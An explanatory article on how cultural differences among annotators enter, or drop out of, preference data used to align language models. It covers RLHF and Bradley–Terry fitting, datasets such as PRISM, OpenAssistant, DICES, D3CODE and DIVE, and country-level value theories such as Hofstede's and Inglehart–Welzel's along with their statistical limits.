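# Cultural variation in human preference data for AI alignment

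## What is preference data, and where does culture enter it?

Preference data are records of which of several responses to a prompt a person preferred, or how that person scored them. Developers of large language models, which generate text by predicting the words likely to come next, use these records to adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training on large collections of text. The people who compare or score the responses are called annotators, and they include paid contractors and volunteers. People from different populations may prefer different responses, and whether the data reflect these differences depends on how developers collect and process the choices. This matters because the adjusted model answers many people who had no part in choosing the responses.

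The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces it from 2017 work on simple robotics and Atari games, through 2020 work on summarising text, to InstructGPT, the 2022 project in which OpenAI applied it to chat, question answering and other open-ended tasks. RLHF's appeal is largely practical. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

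### One prompt, from collection to training

Suppose a user types "I'm struggling with a loss", an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

A developer supplies the prompt, or an annotator types it while chatting with a model. A language model then generates candidate responses, usually no more than four, and the annotator chooses one. Suppose there are two responses. X includes a message about the support of the user's faith, Y includes a reminder that healing takes time, and the annotator picks X. The dataset gains a row containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Many alignment datasets use this format, according to Ziems and colleagues. The row doesn't include the reason for the choice, and it doesn't describe the annotator unless the collectors add more columns.

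Developers use many such rows to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Often they take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. Fitting raises this number for responses that annotators preferred and lowers it for those they rejected. The reward model can then score text that nobody has compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model has to generalize to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users. A choice about grief may therefore affect how the reward model scores a reply to somebody who has just lost a job.

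In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution. Up to a normalising constant, the tuned probability of a response is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. With β at 0.5, a response that scores one point above another has its odds against that other response multiplied by e², or about 7.4. Small gaps in reward can thus become large gaps in behaviour. The starting model still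 counts for a lot, though: if it produced Y a thousand times for every X, a one-point advantage for X leaves Y far more common.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. This makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had a chatbot to tune. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later overview, named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as notable areas of application. For two responses to the same prompt the formula is

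P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_X − r_Y)))

Here P is the probability that an annotator prefers response X to response Y, r_X and r_Y are the rewards of the two responses, and exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. If the rewards are equal, P is one half. If X's reward is one point higher, P is 0.73, and if it is three points higher, P is 0.95. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it, and a single reward has no meaning by itself.

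Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. If X's reward is one point higher than Y's, an annotator who picks X adds 0.31 to the total loss, and one who picks Y adds 1.31. The fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to minimize this total. If 70 of 100 annotators pick X and no other data affect the two rewards, the gap between them settles at about 0.85, where the formula gives X a probability of 0.70.

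The formula has no term for the annotator, so the reward of X is the same number whoever reads it. Liu and colleagues describe this as assuming that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. The 70–30 split could come from a hundred people who mildly prefer X and would each pick it seven times in ten, or from 70 people who always pick X and 30 who never do. Both cases yield the same gap of 0.85. Halpern and colleagues observe that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

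That description is fair for some prompts. Liu and colleagues cite an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model responses. A user asks about the president of South Africa. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources. An annotator who preferred the outdated name would most likely be mistaken or inattentive. A mistake is much harder to identify when an annotator prefers Y for the grieving user.

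Some researchers add a reliability parameter for each annotator, which multiplies the difference in reward. The higher it is, the more closely that person's choices follow the common ranking. There is still only one ranking, so someone who consistently prefers the lower-ranked response is modeled as unreliable rather than as having a different view. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also assumes a single ranking. It replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this supplies no theory of whose preferences count.

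### Where culture can enter or drop out

Return to the grief prompt and consider what someone had to decide before the annotator clicked on X.

Culture can enter preference data through the choice of prompts. Programming questions would give annotators few occasions to differ along cultural lines, whereas condolences, family quarrels and invitations give them many. Annotators also have to fill in what a prompt leaves out. A prompt about grief might not mention who died, how long ago, or whether the user belongs to a religion. One annotator may picture a widow on the day after a funeral, and another a student whose grandfather died last year. They then judge the same two responses with different situations in mind, and the dataset doesn't record what either of them imagined.

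Translation can also change what annotators are judging. The English word "loss" covers a death, a lost job and a lost match. A translator into French can keep some of that breadth with *perte* or use *deuil* (bereavement), which gives French annotators a narrower question than English ones. Each language also has its own set phrases for consolation, so a literal translation of a warm English reply may sound stiff. An annotator who rejects it might be objecting to the wording rather than the sentiment.

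People can choose only among the candidate responses they are shown, which limits what their choices can reveal. Zhang and colleagues point out that survey design researchers have known for decades how strongly the pre-selection of options affects conclusions about a population, but that work on preference learning has largely overlooked this.

Developers next recruit and screen annotators. They often check annotators' answers against their own or against those of other annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that the InstructGPT team "soft" rejected prospective annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Such a rule removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones whose judgments reflect a different cultural background, and developers cannot tell the two groups apart from the agreement score alone.

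The same annotator, comparing the same responses, may answer differently depending on how the question is put. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact (including what a community thinks), or exercise authority as representatives of the public. For the grief prompt, these roles suggest asking, respectively, which reply fits the company's guidelines, which reply most people here would find comforting, and which reply the system ought to give. An annotator from a religious minority could reasonably answer each question differently. Instructions that only ask for the "better" or more "helpful" reply leave annotators to guess which question they are answering, and Coyne suspects that this guessing partly explains why they disagree so often. Time pressure also influences these judgments, and *Deep Reinforcement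 Learning* (2026) lists it with instructions and cultural context among the conditions under which people make them.

Depending on the format, an annotator may choose one of two responses, rank several, or score each one. Developers often split a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons. They then enter each comparison into the Bradley–Terry formula as if it were a separate choice.

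Finally, developers have to combine the answers. If a hundred annotators saw the pair and 70 chose X, the developers can keep all hundred choices, or take a majority vote and record only that X won. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take the majority vote. This discards the 30 choices for Y before the reward model is fitted. Keeping every choice is also a kind of voting rule. Under ideal conditions, with every comparison known and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to another candidate drawn at random. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule for elections in the eighteenth century. When groups of annotators have opposed preferences, the voting rule determines how much each group counts.

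### Surveys, samples and weights

Social scientists had been measuring differences between populations for decades before language models existed, mostly with value surveys. These are questionnaires about general attitudes, given to samples of national populations. The best known is the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues call preference datasets "survey-like", and in both cases people choose from options that someone else prepared. But respondents to a value survey might rate how important religion is in their lives, all on the same scale, while preference data record that an annotator chose X over Y as a reply to one sentence about a loss. A model wrote both replies and could have written others. A devout person may well not want religious counsel from a chatbot, so neither the survey answer nor the choice determines the other.

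To compare populations, collectors also need to know which population each person belongs to. They rely on cultural proxies, which are recorded attributes, such as nationality, ethnicity or language, that stand in for culture. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined 57 papers on language technology and culture from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 per cent used nationality as a proxy.

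Collectors can use a recorded proxy at two points. One is recruitment, where stratified sampling means fixing in advance how many annotators to take from each group. If group A makes up 80 per cent of a country's population and group B 20 per cent, a collector recruiting 1,000 annotators could take 800 from A and 200 from B, which mirrors the population, or 500 from each, which gives a fuller picture of group B. Coyne describes this as a difference between two ideals. A representative pool roughly matches the make-up of the population, and a diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, whatever their share of the population.

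Weighting is applied after the answers are collected. Suppose the population is 80% group A and 20% group B, but the collector took whoever applied and ended up with 900 annotators from group A and 100 from group B. To match the population, each answer from group A gets a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each answer from group B gets a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2. When the developers fit the reward model, they multiply the loss on each choice by its weight, so one annotator from group B counts as much as 2.25 from group A. A project can also recruit equal numbers from each group to get enough answers from both, then weight the answers to match the population's proportions.

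### Two accounts of culture

Recruiting or weighting annotators by group assumes some view of how group membership relates to people's preferences. On the group-trait account, a culture is a set of values or dispositions that the members of a group share on average. Researchers building a dataset on this account would record each annotator's group and look for the kind of reply to the grieving user that the group tends to prefer.

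On the process account, people create and change culture as they interact, so what matters in a reply depends on the situation and the people in it. Zhou and colleagues, who draw this view from sociocultural linguistics, add that one person can have several cultural roles.

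## Whom do the existing datasets ask, and what do they record about them?

Researchers can compare populations only if a dataset includes people from each one and records which population each person belongs to. Early preference datasets often did neither. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a later effort to widen the pool of annotators. It describes the first annotators as a narrow and unrepresentative set of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. It also reports that some samples came from technology communities and that many datasets carried little information about annotators, in some cases not even an ID. Without IDs, researchers cannot tell how many people made the choices in a dataset.

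### OpenAssistant's volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, labelled messages for quality and ranked competing replies. Most of the candidate responses so collected came from people rather than a model. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

Kilcher and colleagues report that English and Spanish dominate, and that with Russian, French and Italian they make up over 83 per cent of the messages. They attribute the amount of English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source programmers, and the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. So the Spanish messages may represent people who follow machine learning in Spanish better than they represent Spanish speakers in general. A small number of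 contributors also supplied a large share of the data.

Kilcher and colleagues state that 89.1 per cent of annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26. These figures appear to come from a form that the team advertised on its Discord server. The 270 people who filled it in were about 2 per cent of the contributors, and probably the keenest. The form was separate from the annotation website, so the dataset records the language of each message but not the age or country of the people who ranked it.

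### PRISM: a profile behind each rating

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to supply that missing information. In November and December 2023, they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the team used samples of at least 300 people each, which Prolific matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific's other workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 country studies and set quotas to give each world region a similar number of places. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

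Each person first completed a survey that asked for their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. People described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers later sorted the answers into categories. They also wrote a short account of their values and instructions for an ideal AI model, then used sliders to show how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy or creativity. Nearly everybody wanted accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinion was far more divided on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

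The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation alone, offering two answers at each turn. Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 reached this stage, and they produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

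An ID links every rating to the rater's survey answers, so researchers can check whether older people rate refusals more harshly, or whether people who say they value creativity reward it in practice. The qualities that people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this.

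PRISM also differs from OpenAssistant in that it did not define a good response for its participants. OpenAssistant's guidelines called for replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and aware of safety. This difference matters for studying culture because annotators often apply somebody else's priorities. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers or the clients who commissioned the data frequently choose which values to favour.

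### What changed with the people in the sample

Kirk and colleagues first asked whether different people raise different subjects. They used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, which placed 70 per cent of them in 22 topics. They then estimated how the chance of choosing each topic varied with each personal attribute, holding the type of conversation constant. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel, Black participants talked less about climate change than White participants, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

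Eleven per cent of these estimates met a significance threshold that about 1 per cent would meet by chance. Identity therefore had some influence on topics, though most combinations of attribute and topic showed no clear effect. People from different backgrounds also asked similar questions. One cluster of near-identical prompts about whether God exists included prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, though they rated the answers differently.

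The ranking of models also varied with participants' location. The researchers treated the ratings as contests between pairs of models, then scored each model by the share of time a random walk would spend on it, stepping from model to model and tending to move towards the winner of each contest. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 stood four places lower among US participants, Meta's small Llama 2 model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Rankings varied with subject matter as well. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse.

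I̶t would be a mistake to read much into any single one of these shifts.

Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people gave very unstable scores, with the top ten models close together. The regions outside the two census samples had at most 900 people between them, so some regional groups probably weren't much larger than 100. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so their order is now mainly of historical interest, while the finding that scores depend on the sample is more durable.

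A simulation then had small panels each choose the model they rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a poor model. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which an average over everyone would hide. No panel could have chosen a model that was most people's favourite, because even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a US participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others.

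### Topic or taste?

People in PRISM rate answers to their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' ratings may come from what each group asked. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men asked more about aliens, and GPT-4 happened to be poor on that topic, men would appear to dislike GPT-4.

Two groups of people can seem to prefer different models because they ask about different topics, even if their members would make the same choices on the same prompts. Suppose model A beats model B in 70 per cent of contests about recipes and 40 per cent of contests about abortion, in both groups. If the first group asks about recipes four times in five and about abortion the rest of the time, A wins 64 per cent of its contests. If the second group does the reverse, A wins 46 per cent.

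Comparing people within a topic only partly controls for differences in what they discuss, because topics are broad. Under "religion and spirituality", one person may want help with a prayer and another a list of contradictions in scripture. Kirk and colleagues used a subset of 6,669 conversations in which everyone had equal numbers of each conversation type, but these types are broad too. Conversations diverge further in later turns, because each person continues with whichever model they rated highest.

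Still, people's own prompts show what they want to discuss, which a fixed list cannot do because researchers have to choose the items before giving them to everyone.

### The same items for many people

Three datasets use that second approach. They contain judgments of safety or offensiveness, not preferences between responses, but their designs show what shared items make possible.

For DICES-990, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited 173 annotators, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. The dataset contains 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Annotators judged the chatbot's last reply in a conversation against 24 safety criteria. Each conversation received 60 to 70 sets of answers, compared with the usual three to five. No annotator saw all the conversations; the published totals imply an average of about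 417 each.

The dataset's personal data are less complete than its ratings. The counts by age group add up to only 117 of the 173 annotators. Only 53 annotators are listed as "Asian", so at least 40 of the 93 annotators in India must have some other label. Perhaps the categories, which follow American usage, made little sense to them.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 annotators in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each annotator rated 40 social media comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and at least three people in each region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The annotators then completed a questionnaire on moral values, covering care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Researchers can therefore test whether people from the same region, or people with similar moral values, give more similar ratings.

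All the comments were in English, and the annotators had to report a high level of English. They could answer that they did not understand a comment. Annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this answer about 6 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. English is mostly a second language in both of the regions with the lower rate, so annotators there may have been less ready to admit confusion. If so, some of their ratings are guesses. Many comments also concern American disputes, and one of those that split the regions most was addressed to supporters of Donald Trump.

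For DIVE, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025, *Whose View of Safety?*) showed annotators prompts with the images that AI models had made from them, and asked how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The 637 annotators fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person judged about 50 of the 1,000 prompt–image pairs, and the researchers divided the work so that nearly every group covered nearly every pair. All the annotators lived in the US or the UK, so a difference between White and South Asian annotators in DIVE may not resemble the difference between people in Britain and people in India.

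All three teams favoured difficult material. Rastogi and colleagues prioritised images on which earlier annotators had split evenly, Davani and colleagues drew half their comments from those likely to divide people, and the DICES conversations were designed to be provocative. This makes differences easier to detect, but it means the datasets can't be used to estimate how much people disagree in everyday use.

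### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every annotator judges every item. In a nested design, each annotator has items that nobody else judges. A simple equation shows why this matters:

y_ai = μ + u_a + v_i + w_ai

Here y_ai is the score that annotator a gives item i, and μ is the average of all scores. The term u_a is how generously annotator a tends to score, and v_i is how favorably annotators in general score item i. The remainder, w_ai, combines this annotator's particular reaction to this item with any error from inattention.

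A crossed design lets researchers estimate u_a by averaging over items and v_i by averaging over annotators. In a nested design, only one person judges item i, so researchers cannot separate v_i from w_ai. If a PRISM participant gives an answer 20 out of 100, the answer may be bad (v_i) or the participant may have unusual tastes (w_ai). Each PRISM participant does rate up to four models on the same prompt, and comparing those ratings cancels out how generously that person rates in general (u_a).

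Even when every rater judges every item, w_ai still mixes settled opinions with careless clicks. To separate the two, researchers would need the same person to judge the same item twice or explain the judgment. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work. Rastogi and colleagues collected 5,372 written comments, which help in some cases.

Full crossing also requires a lot of ratings. Aroyo and colleagues used it in a companion dataset, DICES-350, where 123 annotators in the US each judged all 350 conversations, giving 43,050 sets of answers. If D3CODE's annotators had each judged every comment, they would have supplied nearly 20 million ratings. DICES-990, D3CODE and DIVE instead use partial crossing, in which each person sees some of the items but each population covers all or most of them.

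The number of annotators *per group* on each item is critical for cultural comparison. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would call an item unsafe. With 30 annotators from that population, roughly what DICES-990 has for each country, the estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With three, the minimum in D3CODE, the standard error is 28 points, and a majority of the three will contradict the population's majority 35 per cent of the time. D3CODE can support claims about how a region rates comments on average, because the average covers thousands of comments. Its examples of single comments that divide the regions are much less reliable. DIVE has about one annotator per pair from each of its 30 groups, or about six from each ethnicity.

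### The datasets side by side

The table also includes two newer collections. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment in 2025. In Re3Culture, from *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants rank the values behind their answers.

| Dataset | Year | People | Countries | Languages | Attributes recorded | Annotators per item | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
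| OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues | 2023 | over 13,500 | not recorded | 35 | none beside the ratings; separate survey of 270 people | several | write, label and rank replies |
| DICES-990, Aroyo and colleagues | 2023 | 173 | 2 | English | country, gender, ethnicity, age | 60–70 | judge the safety of chatbot replies |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 2024 | 1,500 | 75 of birth, 38 of residence | English | full survey, including religion, education and stated preferences | 1 | converse with models and rate their answers |
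| D3CODE, Davani and colleagues | 2024 | 4,309 | 21 | English | country of residence, gender, age, social status, moral values | at least 24 | rate the offensiveness of comments |
| DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues | 2025 | 637 | 2 | English | age, gender, ethnicity | about 32 | rate the harmfulness of images |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | – | 5 | several | country | – | choose between responses |
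| Re3Culture, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* | 2026 | – | includes China and Singapore | more than one | country, ranked values | – | answer questions and rank the values involved |

The datasets with the most detailed personal information are all in English. That keeps the wording identical for everyone, but it excludes people who don't read English well, and in many countries those people are likely to differ from the rest in schooling and income. Davani and colleagues warn that the annotators in their dataset, D3CODE, reflect whichever social strata supply online workers in each country. They left out caste because it matters only in particular regions, and sexual orientation because it is sensitive, so the dataset can't be used to find out whether Indian annotators differ by caste.

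### Three countries for one person

"Country" in a dataset can mean a participant's country of birth, residence or nationality, and the choice determines which population's average their answers affect. A woman who was born in Lagos, became a British citizen and now lives in Dubai would count as African in Kirk and colleagues' comparison of topics across regions, which used region of birth. Davani and colleagues used residence, so they would place her in the region they call "Arab Culture". A dataset that used nationality would list her under the United Kingdom.

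Birthplace is a rough guide to where someone grew up, though a poor one for this woman. Residence shows whose customs she deals with now, and nationality is a legal status that may have little to do with either. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two of the three countries in D3CODE's Arab region, residence is an especially weak guide to where someone grew up, because most residents are foreign nationals.

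PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, so at least 37 of the birth countries are represented only by people who have left them. Emigrants may differ from those who stayed, and they have had time to pick up habits elsewhere.

Some datasets also combine dissimilar populations into one group. D3CODE places Singapore with India in an "Indian Cultural Sphere", although most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent. To fill its five ethnic groups, DIVE counted people registered with Prolific as Middle Eastern as East Asian, and Southeast Asians as South Asian. An Iranian and a Japanese annotator in London would therefore both contribute to the "East Asian" average. Researchers can separate such groups again if the dataset keeps the original answers. If it records both country of birth and country of residence, as PRISM does, they can also test whether a finding holds when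 they use one instead of the other.

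## What is the case for describing cultures by shared values?

Sorting annotators by country makes sense only if people from one country share something that affects their answers. On the group-trait account, they share a set of average values, which a survey can measure. The best-known versions of this account come from Geert Hofstede, Shalom Schwartz, and Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel.

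### What the theories claim

Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, described culture as "the collective programming of the mind". His evidence came from questionnaires that IBM gave its employees in dozens of countries between 1967 and 1973. One item asked how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. Hofstede compared the answers by country and found four dimensions along which the countries differed. Power distance is how readily people accept unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is how uneasy they feel in unstructured situations. Individualism contrasts with collectivism, in which people stay loyal to close-knit groups. Masculinity, his name for an emphasis on achievement and assertiveness, contrasts with femininity, an emphasis on care and modesty. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence, using other surveys.

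In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz identifies ten values that individuals in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He treats values as goals that guide a person's life across situations, though people rank them differently. The ten form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, so someone who cares a lot about power will tend to care less about universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Schwartz later developed a separate set of seven orientations for comparing countries, because values that correlate among individuals need not correlate across countries.

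The political scientists Inglehart and Welzel (2010) argue in *Changing Mass Priorities* that industrialisation moves a society from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and obedience, towards secular-rational ones. A post-industrial economy then moves it from survival values, which put order and economic security first, towards self-expression values, which include trust, tolerance and political participation. They attribute the second shift to younger generations in rich countries growing up taking survival for granted. In their account, economic collapse can reverse the shift, as it did in most Soviet successor states in the 1990s. Religious history also has a lasting effect on values, so Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe and the Confucian-influenced societies form separate clusters.

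### From answers to axes

To make country-level dimensions, researchers first average each country's answers to each question. If 1,000 people in each of 60 countries answer ten questions, averaging reduces the 600,000 answers to a table with 60 rows and ten columns. Researchers usually then standardise each column, so that each entry shows how many standard deviations a country is above or below the average country.

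Next they look for columns that rise and fall together. In countries where most people call God very important, people also tend to have strong national pride and to reject abortion and divorce. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such patterns, combines the columns into one score per country:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

Here z₁ is the country's standardised average on the first question, and w₁ is that question's weight. A second set of weights captures a pattern the first set leaves out and gives a second score.

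Factor analysis supplies the weights, but the researchers decide how many axes to keep and what to call them. Inglehart and Welzel named one axis "traditional versus secular-rational", and someone else might have called it "religious versus irreligious". Finally, the researchers plot each country at its two scores to produce the Inglehart–Welzel map.

*Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) offers some theoretical basis for the two axes, deriving one from industrialisation and the other from the rise of post-industrial society. But Inglehart had already found both axes in 1997, so their reappearance in later surveys with new countries is better evidence for them than the derivation.

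### What "over 70 per cent" measures

Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes explain more than 70 per cent of the variance across countries in ten indicators. Each indicator is standardised to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 10, and the two axes account for more than 7 of those 10 units.

The 70 per cent figure depends on the choice of questions. *Exploring the Unknown*, an article written before the 2005–2006 wave of the survey, says that the same two axes accounted for over half of the variance in more than 20 variables. *World Value Survey Data*, a University of Denver page, describes narrowing such a list to five indicators per axis that represent its main themes. Questions chosen this way will fit the axes better than the questionnaire as a whole. Alignment papers sometimes omit this detail. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*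 (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) describes the 70 per cent as a share of cross-national variance in World Values Survey responses, without mentioning the ten indicators.

More importantly, the figure does not measure differences between people, because the researchers averaged individual answers. Here are two invented countries with five people each, who rate the importance of religion and of respect for authority from 0 to 10.

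| Person | Country A: religion | Country A: authority | Country B: religion | Country B: authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **6** | **6** | **4** | **4** |

Country A has the higher average on both questions, so a single "traditional" axis captures the whole difference between the two countries. It explains 100 per cent of the cross-national variance. (With only two countries this is inevitable, since a straight line can always join two points. With 60 countries it would be remarkable.)

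On religion, the ten people's answers have a variance of 8 within each country and 1 between the two country averages, so country accounts for 11 per cent of the total variance. If we pair each person in A with each person in B, the person from B is more religious in six of the 25 pairs. A country's position on the axis therefore doesn't reliably predict one person's answer.

In the table, the more religious country also has more respect for authority, but within both countries the more religious people respect authority less. William Robinson gave the classic warning about such reversals in 1950. In one of his examples, American states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, although immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country. This happened because immigrants had settled in states where the other residents could read.

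The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average, or inferring how two attitudes are related among individuals from how they are related across groups. Hofstede warned against confusing his country dimensions with differences between individuals. Many people seem to have done so anyway. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) discusses Brewer and Venaik's complaint about widespread misuse of national dimensions in research, teaching and training.

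Inglehart and Welzel reply that Robinson's point is not an argument against averages. They note that economists average incomes and demographers average fertility rates, and argue that attitudes can be treated the same way. They are right that a country's average is a legitimate fact about the country. A dataset builder can use it to decide where to recruit, but cannot infer an individual annotator's values from it.

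### Why the averages are useful

The averages are fairly stable from one survey to the next, as they must be to be useful. Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' scores in successive waves of the survey correlate at 0.95 on the survival/self-expression axis and 0.92 on the traditional/secular-rational axis, which makes them about as stable as income per head. These correlations measure countries' relative positions. Nearly all rich countries moved towards self-expression over the period, but they did so more or less together.

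Other survey organisations obtain similar results. Inglehart and Welzel compared two surveys, one from 1999 and one from 2002, on the share of people in 22 societies who never or practically never attend religious services. The two sets of figures correlated at 0.97 and differed by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Average life satisfaction in the World Values Survey and the Gallup World Poll correlated at 0.94 across 97 countries, even though the two surveys used slightly different scales. Schwartz used different questions and different kinds of sample, and found similar groupings among 76 countries.

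The scores also correlate with data that doesn't come from questionnaires. Self-expression scores have an average correlation of 0.77 with ten indicators of economic development, including income per head and internet use, though this drops to 0.57 among high-income countries. *Exploring the Unknown* predicted where countries would fall on the map in the next wave of the survey, including countries not yet surveyed.

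Online workers are often better educated than their compatriots, but a pool made up entirely of graduates can still contain large national differences. Inglehart and Welzel found that American graduates were two and a half times as far from German graduates on the map as they were from other Americans, and almost four times as far from Japanese graduates. In their regressions, nationality explained far more of the variation in these attitudes than education, occupation, income, gender or region did.

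### How alignment researchers use the dimensions

A project that can afford annotators in four countries can use the map to choose countries whose values are far apart. It would learn little about cultural variation from Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The map also shows which combinations of values an annotator pool lacks. Saakyan and colleagues placed the annotators from eight safety datasets on the map and found few from countries that combine traditional with self-expression values, as Mexico does, or secular with survival values, as Russia does.

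Few dataset builders have used the dimensions in this way. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about annotators, most of which had recruited without a theory of culture. CulturalFrames, a dataset of judgments about stereotypes in AI-generated images, did use the World Values Survey in recruitment. Davani and colleagues used Hofstede's dimensions in a supplementary analysis of D3CODE. CREHate, which covers hate speech in five countries, also used them in a supplementary analysis.

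Saakyan and colleagues prefer the World Values Survey to Hofstede's IBM data because the survey has repeated waves and nobody has updated the IBM data in a comparable way. They assign annotators to cultural zones, which are clusters of countries on the survey's cultural map. The zones don't follow geography closely. For example, the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

To assign each annotator a country, they choose country of birth or longest residence over current residence, because recent immigrants may not have had time to adapt. They also choose birth over nationality, because someone with two passports may report whichever one brings better-paid work. Under this rule, whatever her own values, the British citizen who was born in Lagos and now lives in Dubai goes into Nigeria's zone unless the dataset records that she has lived longest somewhere else.

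### IBM employees as a sample of a nation

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney doubts that Hofstede measured national cultures at all. In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and their Consequences* (2002), he challenges Hofstede's assumptions and questions whether national cultures cause behaviour in the systematic way Hofstede supposed. The sample is an obvious worry, since IBM's employees were not a cross-section of any country.

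An unusual sample can still support comparisons if it is unusual in the same way everywhere. Suppose IBM employees are 10 points more individualist than their compatriots in every country. Each country's score is then 10 points too high, but the gaps between countries are correct. Now suppose the excess is 20 points in a poor country, where IBM hired from a small educated elite, and 5 points in a rich one. The gap between those two countries is then wrong by 15 points. The IBM data alone cannot show which case is real.

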